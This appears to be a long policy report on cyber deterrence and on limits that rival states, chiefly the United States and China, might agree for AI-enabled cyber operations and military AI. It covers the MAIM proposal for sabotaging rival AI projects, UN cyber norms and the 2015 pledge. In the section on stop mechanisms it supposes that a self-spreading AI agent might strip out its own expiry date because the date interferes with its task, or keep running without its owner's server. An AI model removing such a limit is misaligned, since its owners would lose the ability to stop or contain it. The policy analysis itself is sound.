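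Surveys suggest that the public makes a similar distinction. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider gave Americans descriptions of an attack on the United States and asked how the country should respond. They varied whether the attackers used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, but kept the damage the same. People were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack. Random assignment makes this convincing evidence that the means of attack affected the answers, though people may react differently to a real attack that leaves them without electricity for several days.

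If, as these results suggest, voters and leaders treat a cyberattack as less serious than a bombing that does equal damage, one hacked power station is unlikely to start a war. But cyberattacks would also be harder to deter, because an attacker who expects a milder punishment may decide that hacking the power station is safer than bombing it.

Individual cases can be just as ambiguous. In 2016 the United States warned Russia about interfering in the presidential election. It reportedly sent one message over the line between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers eight days before the vote. Russian hacking then seemed to slow, which the Obama administration considered a success. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals.

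### The argument from constant contact

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject deterrence as a model for most cyber activity. In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Deterrence succeeds when the opponent does nothing, as when a nuclear power leaves its missiles in their silos.
2. Connected networks bring states into constant contact, and hostile activity never stops.
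3. Many small intrusions can add up to a large advantage, although none of them is serious enough to justify retaliation.
4. A government that waits for a serious attack before it acts will therefore keep losing ground.

They recommend that a government act continuously, finding hostile hackers early and disrupting their operations, inside foreign networks if necessary. US Cyber Command adopted a version of this approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement". Horne's description of British infrastructure as the object of an "ongoing contest between capable adversaries" has a lot in common with this approach.

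The argument is strong for spying and theft, which threats of punishment have not stopped for long. It is much weaker for attacks that would kill people or black out a region, which governments have mostly refrained from. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept a role for deterrence against cyberattacks equivalent to armed attack, so the two sides disagree less than the title suggests.

Nye later argued in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that the two approaches can be combined, since persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence by raising an adversary's costs. In the earlier example, disruption that pushed the AI attacker's cost from 2 back up to 10 would lower the required chance of punishment slightly, from 68 to 60 percent. But an attacker who can use AI to rebuild its servers and code within hours will lose less from each disruption.

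Constant activity also creates a risk of misunderstanding. An engineer who finds foreign code in a power company's network often cannot tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. If American hackers enter a Chinese network to stop an intrusion, Chinese officials may think the Americans are preparing for war. The hackers could reduce this risk by staying out of systems such as power and water, one of the limits governments have tried to negotiate.

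### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed also using the threat of cyberattacks as a deterrent. It would discourage states from racing to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) and using it to dominate everyone else. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

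MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack as a nuclear power does. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres or their power supplies. To reduce the danger, the proposal calls for agreed warnings, inspections, and data centres built away from cities.

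Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They give the main reason to take the idea seriously, which is that governments will be tempted to attack a project that seems to threaten their survival, whether or not anybody writes a theory about it. On this view, MAIM only sets some rules for how governments act on that temptation. They add that advanced AI projects are vulnerable because the data centres are huge and hot, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of chips is easy to interrupt.

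A state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows that the project exists. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know, because spies will concentrate on chips and buildings and may miss a better algorithm. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model needed much less computing power than its American competitors and surprised American officials in January 2025. Work may also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report. The state being spied on cannot tell whether the spies want to check on its work or steal its methods.

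The opposite mistake may be even more dangerous. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service while Washington concludes that China is about to win the race. The earlier example, in which one alarm raised a 1 percent suspicion to only 9 percent, shows how easily this could happen. If a government considers domination by a rival 20 times as harmful as a mistaken attack, it should attack whenever the chance of domination exceeds about 5 percent. It would therefore act on that alarm, even though such alarms are false ten times out of eleven.

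Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least recommends inspections. This is a fair point, but a public doctrine that approves of early sabotage could also make officials more willing to act on a warning that may be false.

**Thresholds.** Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that the line in nuclear deterrence is clear, because a state may own missiles but may not launch them, and the other side can see them coming. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement, as grounds for disruption. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this stage might last only days or weeks, which is too short a time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months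 to years.

They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. They note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but no outsider would see a laboratory cross a line as it raised the share of its research done by AI from 60 percent to 80 and then 95.

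Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make perhaps the best objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so sabotage adds little punishment, and a state that races risks hardly more than one that holds back. In the model above, *R* is close to zero, so racing is worthwhile whenever *sB* exceeds *c*, where *s* is now the chance of finishing before the saboteurs succeed. If a government thinks world dominance is worth 100 times what the project costs, a chance above 1 percent is enough.

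Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the race. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose less alarming methods. If it fortifies its laboratories and refuses to talk, other states will at least know what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would persist under such pressure.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that fortification may make AI projects very resistant to cyberattack, leaving rivals with only the threat of missiles. A rival state would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre and doing nothing. It would also have a reason to strike early, while hacking still worked. Arnold describes the same pressure on the defending side, where a government that expects an attack on its own project may decide to attack first.

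Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and that history gives MAIM mixed support. The Stuxnet code, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delayed uranium enrichment. Some analysts think Iran's later attacks on American banks were revenge. In 2025, fifteen years after Stuxnet came to light, Hendrycks and Khoja still described the American effort as "ongoing". Sabotage delayed the programme but did not persuade Iran to give it up. China could also retaliate far more powerfully than Iran did.

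Attribution is also an unresolved difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on it, because sabotage stops a project whether or not its owner knows who was responsible. But they also want states to send warnings through increasingly severe sabotage, and a warning is of little use if nobody recognises it. Engineers may mistake sabotage for a faulty chip and restart the training run, or blame a foreign government for a fault of their own.

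Both of Rehman's co-authors have also proposed ways to reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive, in separate work for the American think tank RAND. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack. This is deterrence by denial, and it avoids having to guess how close a rival is to a breakthrough. But a rival that relied on sabotage for its safety could see more resilient American data centres as preparation for a rush to superintelligence, so the builders would need some way to show what the data centres were for.

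## Agreed limits on cyber operations

Rival governments can also agree to put some cyber operations off limits. An agreement could restrict targets (no attacks on hospitals), tools (no self-spreading programs that their owners can't stop) or actors (no shelter for criminal hackers). UN members have endorsed voluntary norms that touch on all three, and in 2015 the United States and China made a narrower promise not to steal commercial secrets. How well they kept that promise is the best available evidence on whether rivals would keep similar promises about AI.

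### The eleven UN norms

In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended eleven norms in a report to the United Nations (2015). Three of them tell states what not to do:

- States should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that violates international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.
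- They should not harm another country's authorized emergency response teams, the specialists who help organisations recover from cyberattacks, or use their own teams to attack anyone.
- They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyber operations that violate international law.

The other eight ask states to cooperate on stability, consider all the evidence before blaming anyone, help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help from a country whose infrastructure is under attack, keep supply chains secure and stop malicious tools from spreading, and report software flaws responsibly.

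The United States had pushed for the norms on infrastructure and response teams, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015). The norm on response teams treats them a little like army medics. Every country needs these teams, and they work better when their foreign colleagues trust them. A government that used its team as cover for an attack would damage the trust that helps the team do its work.

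A second group of experts explained in 2021 how states should apply the norms. Their United Nations report lists health care, power, water, finance, transport and elections as examples of critical infrastructure, but lets each state decide what counts in its own territory. The United States recognises 16 critical sectors, one of which includes hotels and stadiums. Few governments will take the label seriously if it covers most of an economy.

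The 2021 group was more precise about how a government should respond to cyberattacks from its territory. The government has to take reasonable steps once it knows about an attack or another government has notified it in good faith, but it doesn't have to monitor every computer in the country. It can acknowledge the notice without accepting that the notice is correct.

Some simple cases show how much the norms leave open:

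| Operation | Do the norms forbid it? |
|---|---|
| An army switches off a rival's power grid in peacetime | Almost certainly |
| It plants code that could switch off the grid later | Probably not, because the grid still works |
| A criminal gang locks a foreign hospital's computers | The host government is at fault only if it knows and does nothing reasonable |
| Spies read a response team's email | Unclear, because the norm forbids "harm" without defining it |

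The second row matters most for rivals preparing for war, since they would want code already planted. The norms also don't restrict anything international law otherwise permits, so a power station that supplies an army may still be a lawful target in wartime.

States have not always followed the norms, even where they clearly apply. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015, five months after a Russian expert had endorsed the norms. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia suffered no penalty under the norms because they don't provide for any.

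### A permanent forum

States have kept reaffirming the norms. In July 2025, a UN working group open to all member states did so by consensus in its final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2025). The Stimson Center notes that the report went through three revisions and ended up much shorter than the first draft. The report mentions the need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to a summary by IISD, a Canadian research institute.

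A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group. It held its first substantive session in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two smaller groups, one on specific security problems and one on helping countries build their defences, are due to meet for the first time on December 7, 2026.

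The new body inherited the old disagreements along with the norms. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, reports that Russia used the July session to press for legally binding agreements. Other states think the existing norms are enough and want governments to apply them. Since the body decides by consensus, either camp can block the other. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that delegates could not settle the agenda in March, when Iran and Russia wanted changes to it. In July, they adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027.

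States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct points out that many of the excluded applicants run networks or study attacks on them, so the diplomats could not hear from some of the people best able to tell them what AI agents can do.

AI was outside the old working group's mandate, but the permanent body can take it up. Its first chair also co-chairs a separate UN dialogue on AI governance, which may help. Still, a new limit on AI-enabled attacks would need the consent of every state that wants to carry them out, so the most likely results over the next few years are practical, such as making the UN's directory of national contacts work in a crisis and agreeing on how the norms apply to ransomware.

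### The pledge of 2015

Two governments can reach an agreement much faster than the 193 members of the United Nations. On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), they also promised timely responses to each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, a ministerial dialogue twice a year, and a hotline for problems with those requests.

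The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Under its terms, a Chinese spy could still steal American fighter jet plans for China's air force, but not tractor plans for a Chinese company.

Pressure for the agreement had built up over two and a half years. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying soon weakened Washington's position, but the indictments of May 2014 renewed the pressure. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against hackers who threaten the American economy, and by late summer the press reported that his officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* quotes Obama calling the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" nine days before the announcement.

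Both leaders kept some flexibility. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama asked whether actions would follow the words and kept sanctions as an option. He also said Xi had warned that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked only that the Chinese government not sponsor the thefts and that it help enforce the law against private hackers.

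### Why the intrusions fell

The best public measurement came nine months later, in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for its interests. They had broken into networks 262 times since early 2013, including 182 times in the United States. Active intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*, a reposted press report. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent drop in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

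A 90 percent drop looks like a triumph for the pledge, but most of the decline came too early. It started in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their announcement. There are at least four explanations, and each has a weakness:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Intrusions dipped again shortly before Xi's visit | The decline was already a year old |
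| American charges and threats of sanctions | The decline started around the time of the May 2014 indictment | The groups did not change their behaviour together, as an order from the top might suggest |
| Xi's reforms | He was centralising cyber units and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain | The main military reorganisation came only in December 2015 |
| New targets or better concealment | Activity against other countries rose, and later operations were stealthier | Many groups would have had to improve their concealment at about the same time |

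FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and treated the pledge as one event in a longer change. This seems right, though the pledge may have helped by giving Xi a reason to discipline hackers he already wanted to control.

The hackers may have moved to new targets. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, a longer version of the Reuters story, cites a researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab who saw a flurry of spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015. FireEye's figures could have missed such a shift because they came mostly from its own customers and products. It is harder to test whether the hackers got better at hiding, because a company can count only the intrusions it finds.

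The numbers also cover all intrusions, whereas the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage. FireEye could see what hackers took, but not what China did with it. In one case, a group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. The software could have had military or commercial uses, so the theft broke China's pledge only if the files went to a company rather than the army.

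Permitted spying became harder to tell from forbidden theft as the hacking resumed. *APT40* (Plan, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) described a Chinese group that targeted engineering, transport and defence firms to help modernise China's navy. The same shipyard can build warships and cargo ships, so this hacking could be either spying or theft.

American officials eventually decided that China had broken the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China was well beyond the bounds of the pledge. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with working for Chinese intelligence in a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies, partly by breaking into firms that manage other companies' computers. China called the charges fabricated. The cybercrime dialogue met three times by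 the end of 2016 and once more, under a new name, in October 2017, then lapsed.

The relapse came as the two countries started a trade war. China already faced tariffs, so it had less to lose from sanctions, and this removed part of the pressure that had produced the pledge. Chinese hacking had also become harder to detect. Recorded Future (2023), an American security company, described a shift towards networks of hijacked machines that hide where an attack comes from, and towards "living off the land", or using software already on the victim's computers instead of bringing in malicious code. It attributed the shift to China's military restructuring, changes in its rules on software flaws, and exposure in the West. Public shaming may therefore have encouraged Chinese hackers to hide their attacks as much as to stop them.

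The pledge seems to have lasted two or three years at most, and nobody knows how much theft it prevented. Even so, there is better evidence that it had an effect than there is for most of the UN norms.

### Code in the other side's power grid

Washington now worries most about intrusions with aims other than stealing commercial secrets. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The group stole little, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a war or major crisis. In a second campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, hackers broke into several American telephone companies and collected call records and some conversations of political figures.

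Under the UN norms, Salt Typhoon looks like ordinary spying on a huge scale. Volt Typhoon is closer to what the infrastructure norm is meant to prevent, but it caused no outages, so it falls into the gap shown in the second row of the first table.

China denies responsibility for both. In 2024 its national computer virus centre published several reports claiming that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story and that criminals were behind the intrusions. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials came closer to an admission at a private meeting in Geneva that December, where the Americans understood them to link the intrusions to US support for Taiwan.

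Beijing makes accusations too. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, on which the country's banks, power grid and telephone networks depend. The NSA neither confirms nor denies such claims. Outsiders can't easily judge them, but the Snowden leaks showed that American agencies had hacked deeply into foreign networks, so both sides probably do this.

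A rule against planting code for sabotage would require both governments to give up something they seem to value. It would also be hard to check if it still allowed spying, because a government caught planting code could claim the code was only for spying. A complete ban on entering certain networks would be clearer, but it would also rule out spying on them, which is a reason to keep the list short.

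### Four limits for AI

**Hospitals and nuclear command.** Hospitals are the easiest target to protect by agreement. No army needs to hack one, the law of war already protects them, and their addresses are public, so listing them reveals nothing. For the same reasons, however, a ban on hacking them would mostly forbid attacks that governments were not going to carry out, and the usual attackers are criminals.

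AI creates one new problem, because a government's software agent might enter a hospital's network by mistake. An operator would have to build a rule against this into the agent, and programmers can disagree about even simple rules. The engineer Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets from real driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, as Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja recount in the podcast *The Double Black Box* (2025). A rule to stay out of hospitals is harder to write than a speed limit, because someone must decide whether it covers a laundry that serves three hospitals, or a data centre that stores medical records alongside army payrolls. Two governments would have to compare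 their answers before the promise meant the same thing to both.

An attack on nuclear command systems could be far more dangerous, because a government whose warning computers fail during a crisis may think a nuclear attack is coming and decide to launch while it still can. Both sides therefore gain from a ban, but each would be tempted to break it just before a war, when disabling the other side's missiles would be most useful. In Schneider's later wargames, teams with this ability were often tempted to use it. Nuclear forces also share some satellites and communication links with conventional forces, so an army that attacked a satellite to blind enemy tanks could accidentally violate the ban. The best version would probably forbid entering a few purely nuclear systems for any purpose, including spying. The victim would still have to detect the intrusion, but neither government could excuse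 one as harmless espionage.

Two attacks in 2017 show why governments might want self-spreading agents to have a stop mechanism. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Before locking a machine, it tried to contact a web address that did not exist. A researcher registered the address for about ten dollars, and new copies stopped working. A month later NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It had no such mechanism and did some $10 billion of damage by an American estimate.

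Even a crude limit, such as making a program expire automatically after 12 hours, can greatly reduce its spread. If the program doubles its copies every hour, one copy becomes 4,096 after 12 hours and almost 17 million after 24, so the limit would prevent more than 99.9 percent of the first day's infections.

Attackers will object to stop mechanisms because defenders can use them too, as a researcher did with WannaCry. An expiry date avoids most of this problem, because a defender gains little by learning it. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's centrifuges, had one. Attackers could also use a stop command that works only with a secret key.

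AI agents make an expiry date both more useful and less reliable. An agent that can rewrite its own code might remove the date, either by mistake or because it interferes with the agent's task. Owners can reduce this risk by keeping the AI model on their own servers, so that switching it off stops the agent's copies. An agent that carries a small model with it could keep running. A workable rule would therefore ban self-spreading programs that can run without their owner's server or past a fixed date.

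Rivals have a selfish reason to accept this limit, since a program that spreads out of control can harm the country that released it. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft. Compliance can also be partly verified, because defenders who capture a copy can check it for the stop mechanism. They could do so only after an attack, but that would be enough to expose a violation.

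**Human approval.** A promise that a person will approve every destructive cyber operation is as hard to check as other promises of human control, but the requirement is still worth adopting for a government's own forces. The Obama administration required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, without any agreement with a rival. Trump loosened the procedure in 2018 so that the military could act faster. Because governments adopt and relax this restraint for their own reasons, a foreign government should not rely on it.

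The remaining proposal concerns people who don't work for either government.

### Keeping AI from criminals and terrorists

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Bessent said afterwards the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was much less specific on May 19, confirming that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Asked what guardrails they had discussed, Trump replied, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* (2026).

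China and the United States signed nothing on AI at the Beijing summit. They created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu (2026) thinks the trade board will leave AI and other hard subjects aside. The dialogue and the incident channel followed in September, but by early December neither government had published a protocol on non-state actors.

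Beijing and Washington both had reasons to want a protocol. Beijing worries about being shut out of American hacking tools, and events that spring gave it grounds to. Anthropic invited organisations to use Mythos to repair their own software, and the programme grew to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries. The company also turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Washington worries that criminals or terrorists will use a model to attack American targets. A protocol without China would leave out the country whose companies publish many of the best freely downloadable models.

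The two governments' interests also conflict over those models, and each would find it hardest to make the concession most useful to the other. The surest way to keep a powerful model from criminals is not to publish it, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But China's companies publish almost all of theirs, and Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold China back. The American government encourages open models too. China would like access to the best American models to find flaws in its own networks. The analyst Paul Triolo has called the idea of giving China such access "politically radioactive", though he also wrote in DigiChina's forum that Washington should at least consider including China in defensive uses.

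A narrower protocol could target people who misuse AI models without restricting the models themselves. For example, if Chinese investigators found that a gang was using a server in Ohio to attack a hospital in Wuhan, they would send the details to a named American office, which would have 48 hours to shut the server down or explain why it couldn't. This would put the UN norms on territory and assistance into practice. The 2015 pledge already included "timely responses" to such requests, but never defined "timely". With a deadline, each government could count how many of its requests the other answered on time, without seeing any secrets.

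The best precedent is Russia's brief cooperation with America against ransomware gangs. After Russian-speaking criminals disrupted Ireland's health service and an American fuel pipeline in May 2021, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors that should be off limits to cyber-attacks. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 suspected members of a ransomware gang at Washington's request. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended. The episode suggests that rivals can act against criminals when they want to, but that they treat such help as a favour they can withdraw.

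A government may also shelter hackers because it uses them. Beijing, for example, would be unlikely to arrest its own contractors. FireEye found that the Chinese groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it often couldn't tell who was acting on orders.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), both American sceptics, argue that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that AI rules would hurt the United States more than China. The record of the 2015 pledge gives them some support. But a protocol on criminals would demand little of either side, and if China did not answer the American office, that office could stop answering China.

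### Whether AI rules will follow the path of cyber norms

The law professor Ashley Deeks predicted much of this slow progress. In her view, people who hope for AI treaties tend to have nuclear arms control in mind, and should look at cyber operations instead. Governments build nuclear weapons, which are hard to make, easy to count and of little civilian use. AI is the opposite in nearly every respect. Deeks (2023), in *The Hurdles to International Regulation of AI Tools*, gives three more reasons for doubt:

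1. The danger from military AI seems less tangible than that from nuclear weapons, and for now less existential.
2. The leading AI states don't see themselves as equals, as the superpowers did in nuclear matters.
3. States keep their AI tools secret.

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), Deeks expects the same mixture that cyber diplomacy produced: broad agreement that international law applies, vague and voluntary norms, unilateral policies, and sanctions or criminal charges against offenders. She expects more detailed rules, for example on testing or on which officials must approve a system, to come from small groups of allies such as NATO, mostly in private. Global agreement, she adds, will be very difficult "absent an international crisis".

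The results of the large forums in 2026 largely matched her prediction. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons were extended for two more years, the A Coruña summit drew fewer signatures than before, and members of the UN's new cyber body began by arguing over its agenda. The evidence on allies is more mixed. Ukraine opened its combat data to British firms, which is closer cooperation than any rivals have attempted. But the United States refused to sign the A Coruña text that many of its allies endorsed.

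The main surprise was that the United States and China agreed on anything. Within seven months they had announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and Bessent had described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Deeks had expected deep mistrust to keep such rivals from serious talks. Her second reason for doubting that they would talk seems to have had the opposite effect, since Beijing became more interested in talking when it realised that it was behind in AI-enabled hacking.

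One defence of Deeks's prediction is that the new understandings look very much like cyber norms. They are vague and voluntary, and neither government has said how it would check them. A weaker defence is that Mythos was the international crisis she had allowed for. This is possible, but if an alarming product launch counts as such a crisis, the exception could excuse almost any failure of the prediction.

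The United States and China have also reached a cyber agreement quickly. In 2015 they went from threats of sanctions to a joint promise within weeks, though about three years later American officials said it had been broken. Deeks's comparison with cyber norms therefore fits 2026 better than her forecast of slow progress does. It suggests that the two governments can agree quickly when one of them feels vulnerable, and that they may abandon the agreement when the pressure passes or relations worsen.

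## Military AI outside combat

A ban on planting code in power grids would require governments to give up something they value in war. Agreements on software that books truck repairs or sorts job applications seem easier to reach because few generals expect that software to win battles, but governments would first have to agree on where combat begins.

### Place, time and function

A use of AI might count as outside combat because it happens far from the fighting, because the country is at peace, or because it plays no part in an attack. These tests of place, time and function often disagree:

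| Use | Far from the fighting? | In peacetime? | No part in an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling truck repairs just behind the front | No | No | Yes |
| Sorting the wounded at a field hospital | No | No | Yes |
| Screening recruits at home during a war | Yes | No | Yes |
| Routing supplies after an earthquake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watching a quiet border with cameras | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the cameras guide gunfire |
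| Helping troops police a protest | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the troops may use force |
| Mapping a rival's military buildings | Yes | Yes | Yes, until planners use the map |
| Flying an armed drone over a war from a base at home | Yes | No | No |

Function is a better test than place or time of whether a military use of AI is outside combat. Place is a poor test because a drone pilot can kill someone on another continent. Time is no better, since a country at war still hires clerks and treats broken legs. Judged by function, the drone strike is combat, while the hiring and medical care are not.

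GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the expert commission attached to the REAIM summits, sorts the effects of military AI by situation: peace and security, armed conflict, and matters beyond armed conflict. That suits a survey, but anyone writing a rule for software also has to consider what the software does, because the same program can run in all three situations.

Classifying software by function also produces difficult cases. Suppose the repair program at an airbase is given the departure time of a midnight raid and decides which bombers to fix first. It is still scheduling repairs, but it now helps determine which bombers fly. A workable rule would count software as part of an attack once its output helps choose the target, the weapon or the timing. That rule would cover the program that ranks bombers for the raid, but a program that reports a worn gearbox would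 still count as outside combat.

Peacetime intelligence is the hardest case because its use can change after the analysis is finished. In March, for example, a program might search satellite images of a rival's territory and label 1,000 buildings as military. If war starts in October, planners might copy those labels onto a target list. If 2 percent of the buildings change use each month, about 130 labels would be out of date by then, and one of those buildings may now be a clinic. Nobody would have broken a combat rule in March, because nobody was planning an attack. The rule therefore has to apply to each new use of the data and require planners to recheck every label before adding it to a target list.

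### Which law applies

In a war, a soldier may generally shoot a man whom a facial-recognition program correctly identifies as a member of the enemy's army, even if the man is asleep. If the same soldier is policing a protest and the program correctly identifies a gang member, human rights law does not let him shoot on that basis alone. He may shoot only to protect someone from an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

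In *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, Rosen (2024) argues that human rights law should govern military AI outside armed conflict because it protects people better than humanitarian law does. She worries that the exceptional rules of war will otherwise become the default everywhere. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Rosen points out that software that only advises people may escape that review.

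Domestic law matters at least as much. In the United States, an 1878 law generally stops the army from acting as a police force unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. Privacy law limits what a border camera may record. But armies are often exempt from laws that bind other employers. For example, American courts have generally held that the main federal law against job discrimination doesn't protect uniformed soldiers, so a recruit rejected by a biased program may have a weaker case than a civilian job applicant rejected the same way.

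Medical triage during a war is an exception, because humanitarian law covers it directly. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, whichever side each fought for.

The two main European agreements on AI mostly leave out defence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence, as does the organisation's 1949 founding statute. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to national security activities, though they acknowledged that human rights law still binds them there.

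The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law suits military AI better. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use, the Act still covers some systems that armies use, so *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) slightly overstates the exemption when it describes defence as entirely excluded. A company that sells the same recruitment program to banks and to an army must build it to the Act's standards, though the army's own use stays exempt. Under the Act's preamble, the ordinary rules also apply when troops use a military camera system to watch a protest, which counts as law enforcement, or use a military system for disaster relief.

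### The 2023 Political Declaration

The broadest international text on military uses of AI outside combat is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a political commitment that the United States launched at the Hague summit in February 2023 and revised that November. It defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, which covers far more than weapons. The trade magazine *Defense and Munitions* listed finance, payroll, accounting, and the recruitment and promotion of personnel among the uses covered.

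The revised text has ten measures. For a program that ranks recruits, they would require an army to:

- give the program a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life;
- look for unintended bias;
- train recruiters to understand its limits and not to trust it too much;
- keep records that the army's own auditors can follow;
- be able to switch the program off if it misbehaves.

These demands are sensible, but each army judges its own compliance. Only "relevant defense personnel" must be able to audit the system, and governments promise to publish only "appropriate" information about the steps they have taken. Senior officials must oversee high-consequence applications, but each army decides whether a system that rejects recruits counts as one.

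Rosen also points out that the measures apply only to military organisations, so a civilian intelligence agency such as the CIA has no obligation under them, even if it uses AI to find targets for an air strike. Coverage is therefore weakest for peacetime intelligence, although its results are more likely to be used in combat than those of any other non-combat use.

Support grew quickly at first. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms*, counted 31 endorsing countries in early November 2023 and 49 by January 2024, including Singapore and Malawi. More than 50 had endorsed by August 2024, but China, Russia and Israel had not.

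Achieving this breadth meant dropping a principle on nuclear weapons decisions, one of 12 in the first version. Kahn suggested that the nuclear powers make a separate promise on that subject, and ten months later Biden and Xi made one in Lima. This supports the case for limited agreements, because China, the rival that mattered most, agreed to the principle after it had been taken out of the larger text.

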